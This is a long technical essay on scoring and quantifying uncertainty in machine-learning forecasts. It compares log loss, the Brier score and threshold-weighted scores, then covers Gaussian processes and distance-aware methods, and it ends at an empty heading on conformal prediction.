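Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the standard account of proper scores in 2007. They call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) quote Gneiting and Raftery's remark that under a proper score the forecaster is "encouraged to be honest and to volunteer his or her true beliefs".

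Let S(p, q) be the expected log loss of a forecaster who states p when the true probability is q. It splits into two parts:

S(p, q) = H(q) + KL(q, p),

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The entropy H(q) is the loss that remains for someone who knows the true probability q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from stating p instead of q, and it is zero only when p equals q. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) makes the same split for proper scores in general. It links the entropy part to aleatoric uncertainty and attributes the divergence part entirely to the model's imperfect knowledge.

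The entropy is the same for any two models, so it cancels when an evaluator subtracts one model's log loss from the other's. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the average log loss over test cases approaches its expected value as the test set grows, even if the model's assumptions are wrong. Log loss is also essentially the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to what happened.

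A small divergence also limits the expected payoff lost by acting on a forecast. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, choosing the best action according to the forecast gives an expected payoff at most √(2 × KL) below the best achievable. This is probably the best theoretical argument for log loss, because a single number bounds the shortfall in every decision problem with payoffs in that range.

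For the clinic's models, however, the limit is too loose to help. Model A's average divergence is 0.0093, so the limit permits a shortfall of up to 1.23 in the clinic's units, where a missed case is a loss of 9. Even the worst policy, treating only the low-risk group, has a loss only 0.70 higher than the best one. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.25, the divergence would have to be less than about 0.0004.

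Propriety alone does not determine how two imperfect models rank, so proper scores can rank them differently. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and one model states 1% while another states 20%. Measured by expected penalty in excess of a forecast of the true risk, the Brier score ranks the first model higher (0.0081 against 0.0100), but log loss ranks the second higher (0.037 against 0.144).

### Averages over decision thresholds

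The two scores disagree because they weight decisions differently. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of decision losses over all decision thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Mark Schervish with showing that it applies to every proper score.

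To derive it, scale the costs so that a needless treatment costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. The treatment threshold is then c. A doctor who follows a forecast of p misses an ill patient whenever the threshold is at or above p, and treats a healthy one needlessly whenever it is below p. If threshold c has weight w(c), the total cost is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc for a patient who is ill, and

∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc for a patient who is healthy.

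With a constant weight of 2, these integrals are (1 − p)² and p², which give the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which give log loss. Andreas Buja and colleagues listed both weights in 2005, along with the one for accuracy, which is concentrated entirely at a threshold of 50%.

The same approach gives the penalty for stating p when the truth is q. The forecast causes a wrong decision only at thresholds between p and q, and a wrong decision at threshold c has an expected cost of |q − c|. The penalty is therefore

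∫ |q − c| w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds between p and q.

When the true risk is 10%, a forecast of 1% leads to the wrong decision at thresholds between 1% and 10%, and a forecast of 20% does so between 10% and 20%. Log loss weights a threshold of 1% by 101, 10% by 11 and 20% by 6, so it penalizes the low forecast much more heavily. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally and rates the low forecast slightly better because it is closer to the true risk.

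This also explains the scores of the two models at the clinic. Model A predicted 9% instead of 15% for one group, so it causes wrong decisions at thresholds between those figures. Model B predicted 8% instead of 1% for the other group, so it causes wrong decisions at thresholds between 1% and 8%. B has the worse Brier score because its range is wider. Log loss also puts extra weight on low thresholds, which raises B's penalty from 1.4 times A's under the Brier score to 2.8 times A's. But the clinic uses a threshold of 10%, where only A causes wrong decisions.

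An evaluator who does not want to choose weights can instead plot the loss at every threshold. Werner Ehm and colleagues proposed these plots, called Murphy diagrams, for cases where the eventual decision is unknown. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model does at least as well under every proper score. The curves for A and B cross between thresholds of 8% and 9%, so each model does better under some proper scores.

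### Which scores match which decisions

Schneider and colleagues extend the threshold argument to other scores and other kinds of decision. Let U_θ(f, y) be the payoff from acting on a set of forecasts f when the outcomes are y. The parameter θ describes the decision, and might be the threshold c or the penalty λ for abstaining. A score M is decision-aligned with a family of decisions if there is a nonnegative weighting π such that, for any outcomes y, some strictly increasing function h_y satisfies

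h_y(M(f, y)) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ for all forecasts f.

In words, the score must rank any two sets of forecasts the same way their average payoff does, including ties. The researchers call π a prior because it expresses a belief about which decisions people will face, although its total weight need not be 1 or even finite.

They rule scores out mainly with the separability lemma, which applies to decisions whose total payoff is an average over cases, such as whether to treat each patient. For these decisions, whether a change to one patient's forecast improves or worsens an aligned score must not depend on the forecasts for other patients.

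ECE does not do this, because the effect of changing one patient's forecast depends on the other forecasts in the same bin. Suppose an evaluator puts one ill patient and one healthy patient in a bin for forecasts between 40% and 60%. If the healthy patient's forecast is 45%, raising the ill patient's forecast from 45% to 55% lowers the ECE from 0.05 to 0. If the healthy patient's forecast is 55%, the same change raises the ECE from 0 to 0.05. The consequences of treating or missing the ill patient are the same in both cases. Maximum calibration error and ranking measures such as AUROC have a similar problem because they also depend on how the forecasts for different cases combine.

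The table gives the results for three kinds of decision. The middle column covers numerical predictions, where the model either answers or abstains. A dash means the researchers did not analyse that combination.

| Score | Treat or not | Answer or abstain | Select the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Aligned, weight 1/(c(1 − c)) | Aligned only above a minimum variance and penalty | Not aligned |
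| Brier score | Aligned, weight 2 | – | Not aligned |
| Accuracy | Aligned, all weight at 50% | – | Not aligned |
| Mean squared error | – | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| ECE and maximum calibration error | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Ranking measures | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |

Selecting the top k means choosing a fixed number of items from a pool, as a recommendation system does. The payoff depends only on the selected items, while every score in the table depends on the whole pool. The proof for yes-or-no outcomes uses a pool with no good items, so every selection has a payoff of zero. But forecasting a 25% chance that each item is good gives a log loss of 0.29, while forecasting 75% gives 1.39.

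That proof shows that the definition is strict: a score can fail it by registering a difference that has no effect on the decision. Such a score may still choose the better model most of the time. "Not aligned" therefore means that the score is not guaranteed to follow the payoff, and only experiments can show how closely it does so in practice. For the same reason, the separability lemma does not contradict the earlier guarantee for people who act on perfectly calibrated forecasts.

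The restricted result for log loss involves a model that predicts a number with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The model answers if σ² is at most the abstention penalty λ. Its cost is then (y − μ)², and otherwise it is λ. Schneider and colleagues weight the penalties by ε/λ², where ε is a minimum that every penalty and every predicted variance must exceed. The average cost for one prediction is

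∫ λ × (ε/λ²) dλ from ε to σ², plus (y − μ)² × ∫ (ε/λ²) dλ from σ² to infinity,

which equals ε ln(σ²/ε) + ε(y − μ)²/σ².

Apart from a constant and a factor of 2ε, this is the Gaussian log loss, ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Without the minimum, the first integral would be infinite, so the alignment would fail. The weighting also favours small penalties for abstaining, with half of the weight on penalties between ε and 2ε and 90% on penalties below 10ε. Mean squared error corresponds to the opposite extreme, where the penalty for abstaining is infinite and the model always answers.

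### Choosing the weights

Schneider and colleagues call all these implicit weightings "pathological", meaning that each one concentrates on a single point, is uninformative, or puts unbounded weight on extreme cases where uncertainty estimates matter least. Log loss is in the last group because its weight becomes infinite as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. At a threshold near 0, needless treatment does almost no harm, so treating everyone is close to the best policy and the forecasts hardly matter.

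Their alternative, prior-weighted utility scores, makes the weighting explicit. The evaluator chooses a family of decisions and a plausible prior, then uses the average cost as the score:

M_π(f, y) = −∫ U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ.

Such a score is aligned by construction, and it is proper as long as the average is finite. For yes-or-no decisions, the researchers use the weight 110c(1 − c)⁹, a Beta(2, 10) distribution. It peaks at a threshold of 10%, and 90% of it lies between 3.3% and 36.4%. A missed case is about 29 times as harmful as a false alarm at the lower limit and about 1.7 times as harmful at the upper limit. The resulting score belongs to a family that Buja and colleagues had already proposed. For abstention, the researchers assume a penalty of roughly a tenth of the variance in the data, and for selection they assume that people typically pick the top 1%. They chose these priors from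 general knowledge of such tasks before running experiments, and did not tune them to the results.

The table applies several weightings to the clinic's two models. Each entry is the extra penalty a model receives compared with stating the true risks, so only entries in the same row are comparable.

| Score or weighting | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0093 | 0.0259 | A |
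| Brier score | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | A |
| Beta(2, 10) | 0.0038 | 0.0044 | A |
| Equal weight from 5% to 15%, none elsewhere | 0.0090 | 0.0083 | B |
| All weight at 10% | 0.0250 | 0 | B |

The Beta(2, 10) weighting peaks at the clinic's threshold but still ranks Model A, the wrong model for the clinic, above Model B. Under this weighting, B's failures at thresholds between 1% and 8% count for more than A's errors between 9% and 15%. Only weighting a narrower range of thresholds reverses the ranking. An explicit prior can therefore improve on log loss across many clinics without ranking the best model for a particular clinic first.

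*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) notes that a weighted score is strictly proper only if almost every threshold has some weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that scores restricted to a range of thresholds remain proper but are no longer strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 15%, for example, forecasts of 1% and 4% always get the same score. This would be a serious problem if another hospital later used the model with a threshold of 2%.

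Spreading a score's weight over many decision thresholds makes sense when nobody knows how people will use a model. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes a smooth weighting as a mixture over a continuous range of applications. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two reports about the same question, one of 30% and the other of 80%. The answers range from 55% to 86%, but four of the formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, so accuracy, which uses only that threshold, cannot distinguish them.

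The unbounded weight in log loss also depends on how the penalties for errors are scaled. Schneider and colleagues scale every decision so that the penalties for the two possible errors sum to 1. The 2013 paper instead uses 1/c for a missed case and 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm, which leaves the decision threshold at c but raises the stakes when one error is much worse than the other. With these penalties, log loss weights every threshold equally, since ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p. The score is the same under both conventions, so "unbounded weight on extreme cases" could also be described as equal weight on decisions with very different stakes.

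Those decisions may be the ones that matter most for safety. If a missed case is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. A model that estimates the risk at 0.01% when it is really 1% then leads to a very harmful decision. Log loss penalizes that error by 0.036, compared with 0.0001 for the Brier score. The Beta(2, 10) weighting puts only about 0.5% of its weight on thresholds below 1%. Schneider and colleagues' stronger objection is that log loss and the Brier score treat thresholds above and below 50% symmetrically. Half of the Brier score's weight therefore goes to decisions where a false alarm is worse than a missed case, which is unlikely in disease screening.

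Log loss is exactly the right score for repeated betting. Suppose a gambler divides all their money between "ill" and "healthy" before each patient's outcome, in proportion to a model's stated probabilities. If the odds are fixed, each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by the odds and by the probability the model gave to that outcome. The difference between two models' log losses is then the difference between the long-run growth rates of gamblers who use them. A gambler using Model A would double their money relative to one using Model B about every 42 patients. Every change in a forecast changes the gambler's bet, whereas the clinic acts differently only when a forecast crosses 10%.

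The criticism of log loss is sound, though "pathological" is too strong a word. A reader who sees only that one model has a lower log loss does not learn at which thresholds it is better. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting several prior-weighted scores alongside the standard ones, but warn that someone could choose a prior to favour a particular model.

### One outcome at a time

Log loss and the Brier score are usually computed for one outcome at a time and then averaged, so no choice of weights can make them reflect how a model predicts different outcomes are related.

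*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For a single toss, the correct forecast is a 50% chance of heads with either coin, and the expected log loss is 0.693 for both. But the probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other.

Suppose someone gets 100 tosses, can choose either coin for each one, and wins £1 for each head. Tossing only the fair coin wins £50 on average. A better plan is to toss the unknown coin once, keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails, which wins nearly £75 on average. The single-toss forecasts give no reason to prefer this plan, because they are the same for both coins.

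The same gap can matter when safety depends on a backup. Suppose that each of two brakes has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both brakes fail one time in 10,000. If the brakes share an unknown design flaw that always affects both or neither, both fail one time in 100. Scoring the forecast for each brake separately gives the same result for a model with independent failures as for one with a shared flaw.

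Wen and colleagues give a similar example with film recommendations. A system can suggest two of four films to a customer, who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first film will almost certainly please one type and displease the other, and the second film does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the customer. The other two films each have a 62% chance overall. A system that ranks films individually picks those two, and more than 10% of customers like neither. Suggesting the first two would give nearly every customer a film they enjoy.

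Their remedy is to score joint predictions, which give a probability to a whole set of outcomes. If the second coin has two identical sides, the log loss for ten tosses is 6.93 for a model that treats the coin as fair and 0.69 for one that gives all heads and all tails a probability of one half each. The limit of √(2 × KL) also applies to decisions that depend on several outcomes if the KL divergence is calculated between joint predictions.

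Single predictions would reveal the difference if the models could update after every toss. The fair-coin model would keep forecasting 50%, while the other would predict every later toss with certainty after the first. The log losses for successive tosses would then add up to the joint log loss. But a fixed model scored on a standard test set does not update between predictions.

Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for repeated choices among K options. If a model can jointly predict τ rounds of outcomes with a divergence of at most ε, a suitable algorithm's average shortfall per round eventually falls to at most K/√(2τ) + √(2ε). This condition is demanding because, with ten options, even perfect predictions must cover 5,000 rounds jointly to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1.

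Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that joint log-likelihood adds little in practice because it depends almost entirely on the quality of the single predictions. They proposed measuring the correlations between predictions instead. Wen and colleagues replied that this alternative applies only to numerical outcomes and that two models with the same single predictions can lead to very different decisions. The coin example supports their second point but does not show how often real models differ in this way.

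### Scoring the model's ignorance

The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, while that about the other coin is epistemic until someone tosses it. Some models try to express this difference by giving a distribution over probabilities, called a second-order prediction. The distribution puts all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and splits it equally between 0% and 100% for the other.

Bengs and colleagues ask whether any score can reward a model for reporting this distribution honestly, as proper scores do for ordinary probabilities. Their answer is largely negative, and the coins show why. Suppose that a forecaster reports a distribution R and receives a score L(R, heads) or L(R, tails) after one toss. If the forecaster's real belief has an average probability of heads m, the expected score is

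m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

This formula depends on the belief only through m. Since m is 50% for both coins, the same report has the best expected score for both. No score based on one toss can therefore make the honest report the only best one for each coin. Bengs and colleagues prove a more general result that covers both categorical and numerical outcomes. They also point out that each case has a true probability but no true distribution over probabilities, so there is no true distribution for a second-order prediction to match.

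Many training methods use scores of this kind anyway. A common method draws a probability from the reported distribution and applies an ordinary loss to it. If that loss is the squared error, its average equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the reported distribution. The model then does best by reporting zero variance, as if the probability were known exactly. Designers counteract this by adding a penalty that pulls the model towards reporting a spread-out distribution. The reported uncertainty about the probability then depends partly on the strength of that penalty, which the designer chooses.

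Scoring two outcomes that share the same unknown probability avoids part of the problem. The chance of two heads is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, so an ordinary proper score for pairs can distinguish the two beliefs. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies this idea to pairs of labels for the same image. Knowing the first label helps predict the second if the model only lacks data, but not if the image is truly ambiguous. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) also proposes learning from pairs. This works for images that several people can label, but a hospital cannot observe the same patient's outcome twice. It would have to use joint predictions for different patients, and the model would need to represent how their outcomes are related.

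Schneider and colleagues limit their analysis to ordinary probabilities, arguing that a decision-maker who maximizes expected payoff needs only a single distribution when it is time to act. This holds when the decision can't be postponed, but a doctor who could order another test first also needs to know how much the test might change the forecast.

### Log-likelihood and other goals

Some researchers use log-likelihood to judge how well a fast approximation matches the exact posterior, the distribution over a model's parameters that follows from the data and the model's assumptions. Deshpande and colleagues give several simple examples in which this method fails. They report test log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

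In one example, they generated 100 data points in which y rises with x and the noise also grows with x. They fitted a straight line under the false assumption of constant noise. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval of 0.63 to 1.07 for the slope, so an analyst would conclude that x and y are related. They then made an accurate approximation of this posterior progressively wider. Its test log-likelihood improved because the wider predictions covered more of the scattered data. The version with the best score gave an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero, so an analyst using it would no longer conclude that x and y are related.

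A similar problem arose with SWAG, a standard method that builds an approximate posterior from the last stages of training. The model was a straight line fitted to 500 points from a curve. The SWAG setting with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation of the exact posterior. Its interval for the slope was −4.46 to 0.74, compared with −1.96 to −1.79 for the exact posterior.

The exact posterior may not be a good target when the model is wrong. In the second example, the model assumed too little noise, which made its posterior overconfident. The slope used to generate the data was −2, just outside the exact interval. Log-likelihood therefore correctly favoured wider predictions, but the selected interval was so wide that it left the direction of the relationship in doubt.

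This defence does not cover a third example, in which the model's assumptions were correct but there were only ten data points. Two of the approximations had clearly better test log-likelihoods than the exact posterior. With so little data, even the exact posterior's predictions can be some way from the truth, and an approximation's may happen to be closer. Test log-likelihood measures how close the predictions are to the process that generates the data, not how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one.

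Log-likelihood can also rank models differently from other measures of prediction. Deshpande and colleagues generated data around a straight line, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The first model had the right line but the wrong type of noise. The second had the right type of noise, but its line was slightly too high or too low at most points. After training on 100,000 points, the second model had the better test log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420), but the first made more accurate point predictions, with a typical error of 1.000 against 1.025. The test set had 395,000 points, so chance does not explain the difference in rankings.

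When outcomes are rounded, a model can raise its log-likelihood without limit. If a weather station records temperatures in whole degrees, a forecaster who uses a continuous distribution can place very narrow spikes at the whole numbers. The density at the recorded values grows as the spikes narrow, although the forecast becomes no more informative about the weather. Deshpande and colleagues credit this observation to two papers from 2005.

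They still consider test log-likelihood a potentially compelling choice when the aim is prediction. They advise stating the aim first and choosing the measure to suit it. To check an approximate posterior, they suggest using models simple enough for the exact posterior to be available, or comparing the approximation with a slower method known to be reliable.

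## Simple baselines whose behaviour follows from their construction

We can sometimes work out how a method will behave on unfamiliar inputs without testing it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, the most widely studied kind of neural network, make predictions with almost total confidence when an input is far enough from the training data.

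A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region, each class score is a linear function of the input. An input moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually crosses the last boundary, and from then on every score changes at a constant rate. With two classes, the network gives the leading class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two scores. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability is 99.3% after 10 units and 99.995% after 20.

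The only condition is that no two classes' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak. A common way to recalibrate a network is to divide all its scores by a constant, but this only moves the problem farther out. If the constant is 2, the input has to be twice as far away to reach the same confidence. Abstaining when confidence is low does not help either. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) adds that an ensemble has the same problem if all its members are confident far from the data.

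The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It also does not cover the smooth units that many newer networks use in place of ReLUs. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that used one type of smooth unit, the GELU, and found that its output still diverged on both sides of the training data.

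Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with an older design, the radial basis function network. Each training example adds a bump of the form e^(−γr²) to the class scores, where r is the distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the K classes have almost equal scores and each gets a probability near 1/K. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K whenever the distance to the nearest training example is at least

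√[ (1/γ) × ln( a / ln(1 + Kε) ) ],

where a is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and a = 10, any input more than 2.5 units from every training example gets a probability between 49% and 51%.

### What qualifies as a constructed baseline

The main feature of a constructed baseline is a property that an evaluator can derive before seeing any test score, and the radial basis function network has such a property. The derivation must also rest on stated assumptions, so that a critic can ask whether they hold for the data. The method should have few settings, because someone could adjust each one until the score looks good.

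A deep ensemble may perform very well, but it does not qualify as a baseline of this kind because no derivation predicts how much its members will disagree about an unfamiliar input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) draws a similar distinction between conformal prediction, which guarantees its coverage for finite samples under minimal assumptions, and deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks, which rely more on empirical checks.

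An ordinary ReLU network has a property that can be derived from its construction, but it is an undesirable one. A baseline's property must therefore also be one that a user would want, such as uncertainty that grows far from the data or a fixed rate of coverage. No method discussed here has both of these properties without further assumptions.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before seeing any data, it assumes that the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which says how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is

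k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2),

where d is the distance between the two inputs. The kernel is 1 when the inputs coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive the predictions in a chapter called *Regression*. At a new input x\*, the remaining variance of the function is

V = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*.

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. In the second term, K holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, k\* holds those between the new input and each training input, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

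With a single training point and a noise variance of 0.1, K is just the number 1, and the formula becomes

V = 1 − e^(−d²)/1.1.

At the training point, V is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09. It rises to 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3, where the measurement provides almost no information. Each of these figures is 0.1 higher when predicting a new noisy measurement rather than the function itself. The predicted value also returns to its starting value as distance increases. If the measurement was 2, the prediction is 1.82 at the training point, 1.10 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 3.

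More measurements at the same place cannot make the model confident elsewhere. A thousand measurements reduce the variance at that place to 0.0001, but the variance at a distance of 3 is still 0.9999.

The variance depends only on where the training inputs are, not on the outcomes measured there. An engineer could therefore map the model's uncertainty before taking any measurements. The drawback is that surprising outcomes do not widen the error bars. A measurement of 50 leaves the same variance as a measurement of 0.5, although 50 is practically impossible under the model's assumptions. Outcomes can affect the variance only if someone uses them to re-estimate the kernel's settings.

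Those settings matter a great deal. The kernel above has a length scale of 1, which is roughly how far the input has to move before the function changes much. For a length scale of ℓ, the exponent is −d²/(2ℓ²). The table gives V for three choices of ℓ.

| Distance from the training point | ℓ = 0.3 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

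Suppose the true length scale is 1 but the user chooses 3. At a distance of 1, the model's variance is 0.19, while the average squared error of its prediction is 0.77. At a distance of 3, the figures are 0.67 and 1.32, so the prediction is worse there than one that ignored the measurement. The variance still grows with distance, but too slowly. Someone who abstains when it exceeds a fixed limit would accept predictions up to three times as far from the data as they should.

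Users normally choose the settings that give the training data the highest probability. In an example from *Regression*, the data were clearly more probable under the true length scale of 1 than under 0.3 or 3. At 0.3 the model fitted noise as if it were real variation in the function, and at 3 it attributed real variation to noise. But such a comparison only covers the kernels the user thought to try.

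Exact Gaussian process calculations are also slow, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points. One remedy is to use only the training points nearest to the new input. *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson, 2026) proves several results about this method without requiring the data to follow the Gaussian process's assumptions. As the training set grows, the average squared error with m neighbours approaches the noise variance times 1 + 1/m, which is 5% above the minimum for 20 neighbours. The length scale and other settings also affect this error less as the training set grows, so a poor choice adds little error when data are plentiful.

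The same theory shows how much data "plentiful" can mean. For functions and kernels of a certain smoothness, the bound on the error in estimating the function shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2 + D)), where n is the number of training cases and D the number of input dimensions. Halving the bound takes four times as much data with two dimensions and 2,048 times as much with 20. These results describe average error on inputs like the training data, so they are of little use for judging error on unfamiliar inputs.

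### Distances in many dimensions

Distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If two points are drawn from a standard normal distribution in D dimensions, the distance between them is about √(2D), give or take 1. With 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are between 43 and 47 units apart. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 would then assign almost maximum uncertainty to every new case, even those from the same distribution as its training data.

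Real images are less spread out than this, but distances between their pixels can be misleading, because moving a striped shirt a few pixels to the left can change more pixel values than replacing the person who wears it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls distances between raw images less meaningful for this reason, and describes the usual solution. A neural network first converts the image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and a Gaussian process then uses the distances between features.

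The Gaussian process's guarantee applies to the features, not the original inputs. The network can give an unfamiliar input the same features as a training example, which researchers call feature collapse. The Gaussian process will then be as confident about the unfamiliar input as about the training example.

Training can encourage a network to give different inputs similar features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the usual training objective includes a penalty equal to the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²I, where K is the kernel matrix and σ² is the noise variance. For two training points with a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 − k², where k is the kernel value between their features. It falls from 1.21 when the features are far apart to 0.21 when they coincide, so the network can improve its objective by moving them together. A network that does this may also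 map unrelated inputs to the same features.

The team tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used each network's uncertainty to distinguish photographs of house numbers from familiar images, and measured the AUROC. Without any constraint on the features, one method's AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, although the network classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly. With a constraint that discourages collapse, its AUROC was 0.959. A second method's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained versions also used a different type of network, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

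### Distance-aware networks

Liu and colleagues provide a theoretical reason for a forecaster to keep track of distance. They assume that a model can learn the right probabilities for familiar inputs, but that nature may choose any outcomes at all for unfamiliar ones. The forecast with the best worst-case Brier score or log loss is then

P(familiar) × (the model's forecast) + P(unfamiliar) × (1/K for each of K classes).

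To produce reliable uncertainty estimates, a model needs to estimate how likely an input is to be familiar. Liu and colleagues argue that this requires distance awareness, meaning that the model's uncertainty must increase with distance from the training data under a suitable measure. Finding that measure is the hard part. For sentences, for instance, it should reflect differences in meaning rather than spelling.

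Their method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It replaces the last layer of a network with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how far the earlier layers can distort distances. The earlier layers have the form x + g(x), so each one adds a correction to its input. If no correction changes by more than α times the distance between two inputs, then after L such layers the distance between their features is

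at least (1 − α)ᴸ and at most (1 + α)ᴸ

times the original distance. When α is less than 1, the lower limit is above zero, so two different inputs can never have identical features.

This guarantee is weak. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, the network can still shrink some distances by a factor of 1,024 and stretch others by a factor of 58, so an unfamiliar input could end up much closer to the training data than a familiar one. A smaller α gives tighter limits but leaves the network less able to learn.

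The proof also requires as many features as inputs, whereas practical networks usually have far fewer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice. A useful classifier has to ignore some differences between inputs, such as the lighting in a photograph. They therefore try to preserve distance only approximately and tune the limit on the corrections, which gives up part of the advance guarantee to improve predictions.

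Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, tried to reduce the number of dimensions while preserving distances. Their model estimates the condition of capacitors in a particle accelerator from long electrical signals. They replaced the network's first layer with a singular value decomposition, which keeps the 64 directions in which the training signals vary most. Treated as vectors, the signals became shorter by at most about 0.015, from original lengths of more than 39. However, because the directions are chosen using the training data, a new kind of fault that changed the signal only in the discarded directions would have no effect on the features.

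SNGP has another weakness at the output, where it saves time by approximating the Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features. This makes the output a linear model with a finite number of unknown weights. Enough data of any kind will determine those weights, so the uncertainty eventually shrinks everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this using training data with a gap in the middle. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as where the model had data. Their own method, DUE, uses a different approximation that behaves more like an exact Gaussian process, and it remained uncertain in the gap.

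In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues proposed deep deterministic uncertainty, a simpler alternative that needs no Gaussian process. It trains an ordinary classifier with a similar limit on distortion, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. A new input counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all these distributions. The entropy of the classifier's output represents aleatoric uncertainty. This method too will miss an unfamiliar input if its features resemble those of the training data.

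What remains of the original guarantee depends on the method. An exact Gaussian process on top of a network is still uncertain about inputs with unfamiliar features, but whether the network gives unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar features has to be tested. Gillis and Trappenberg add that SNGP, as a single network, does not represent the possibility that another training run would have found a quite different solution, which an ensemble is meant to capture.

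### Nearest neighbours

The most basic distance method measures how far an input is from its k-th nearest training example and treats large distances as a warning. Users can apply it to the features of a network they already have, and k is almost the only setting. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), Sun and colleagues showed in 2022 that this simple distance detected unfamiliar inputs as well as the best methods then available. The distance can show which inputs are less familiar, but it is not a probability, so it can't show how likely the model is to be wrong.

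It also depends on what the network has learned to represent. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) examines networks trained on a single type of image. If a network is trained only on chest X-rays, representing that an image is an X-ray never helps it tell one diagnosis from another. A holiday photograph could then have features similar to those of an X-ray. Starting from a network pretrained on varied images did not solve the problem, because further training on one type of image removed the relevant features. In one test, a standard network of this kind accepted 38.9% of images from other domains at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

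Even a perfect measure of distance would not show whether the model's answer is correct. Rocha and colleagues make this objection using outcomes generated by a known mathematical law. For 56.3% of the distant test questions, the training data leave only one possible answer, so someone who recovers the law from the data can answer them. Distance-based methods rated these questions as the most uncertain, and an ensemble of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers to them.

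The exact percentage depends on the law the team chose, but the objection is sound. Tide tables, for example, are reliable for dates far beyond any in the records. If a person can safely take over from the model, needless warnings mainly waste time. They are more serious when nobody can take over, or when people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them.

### Conformal prediction

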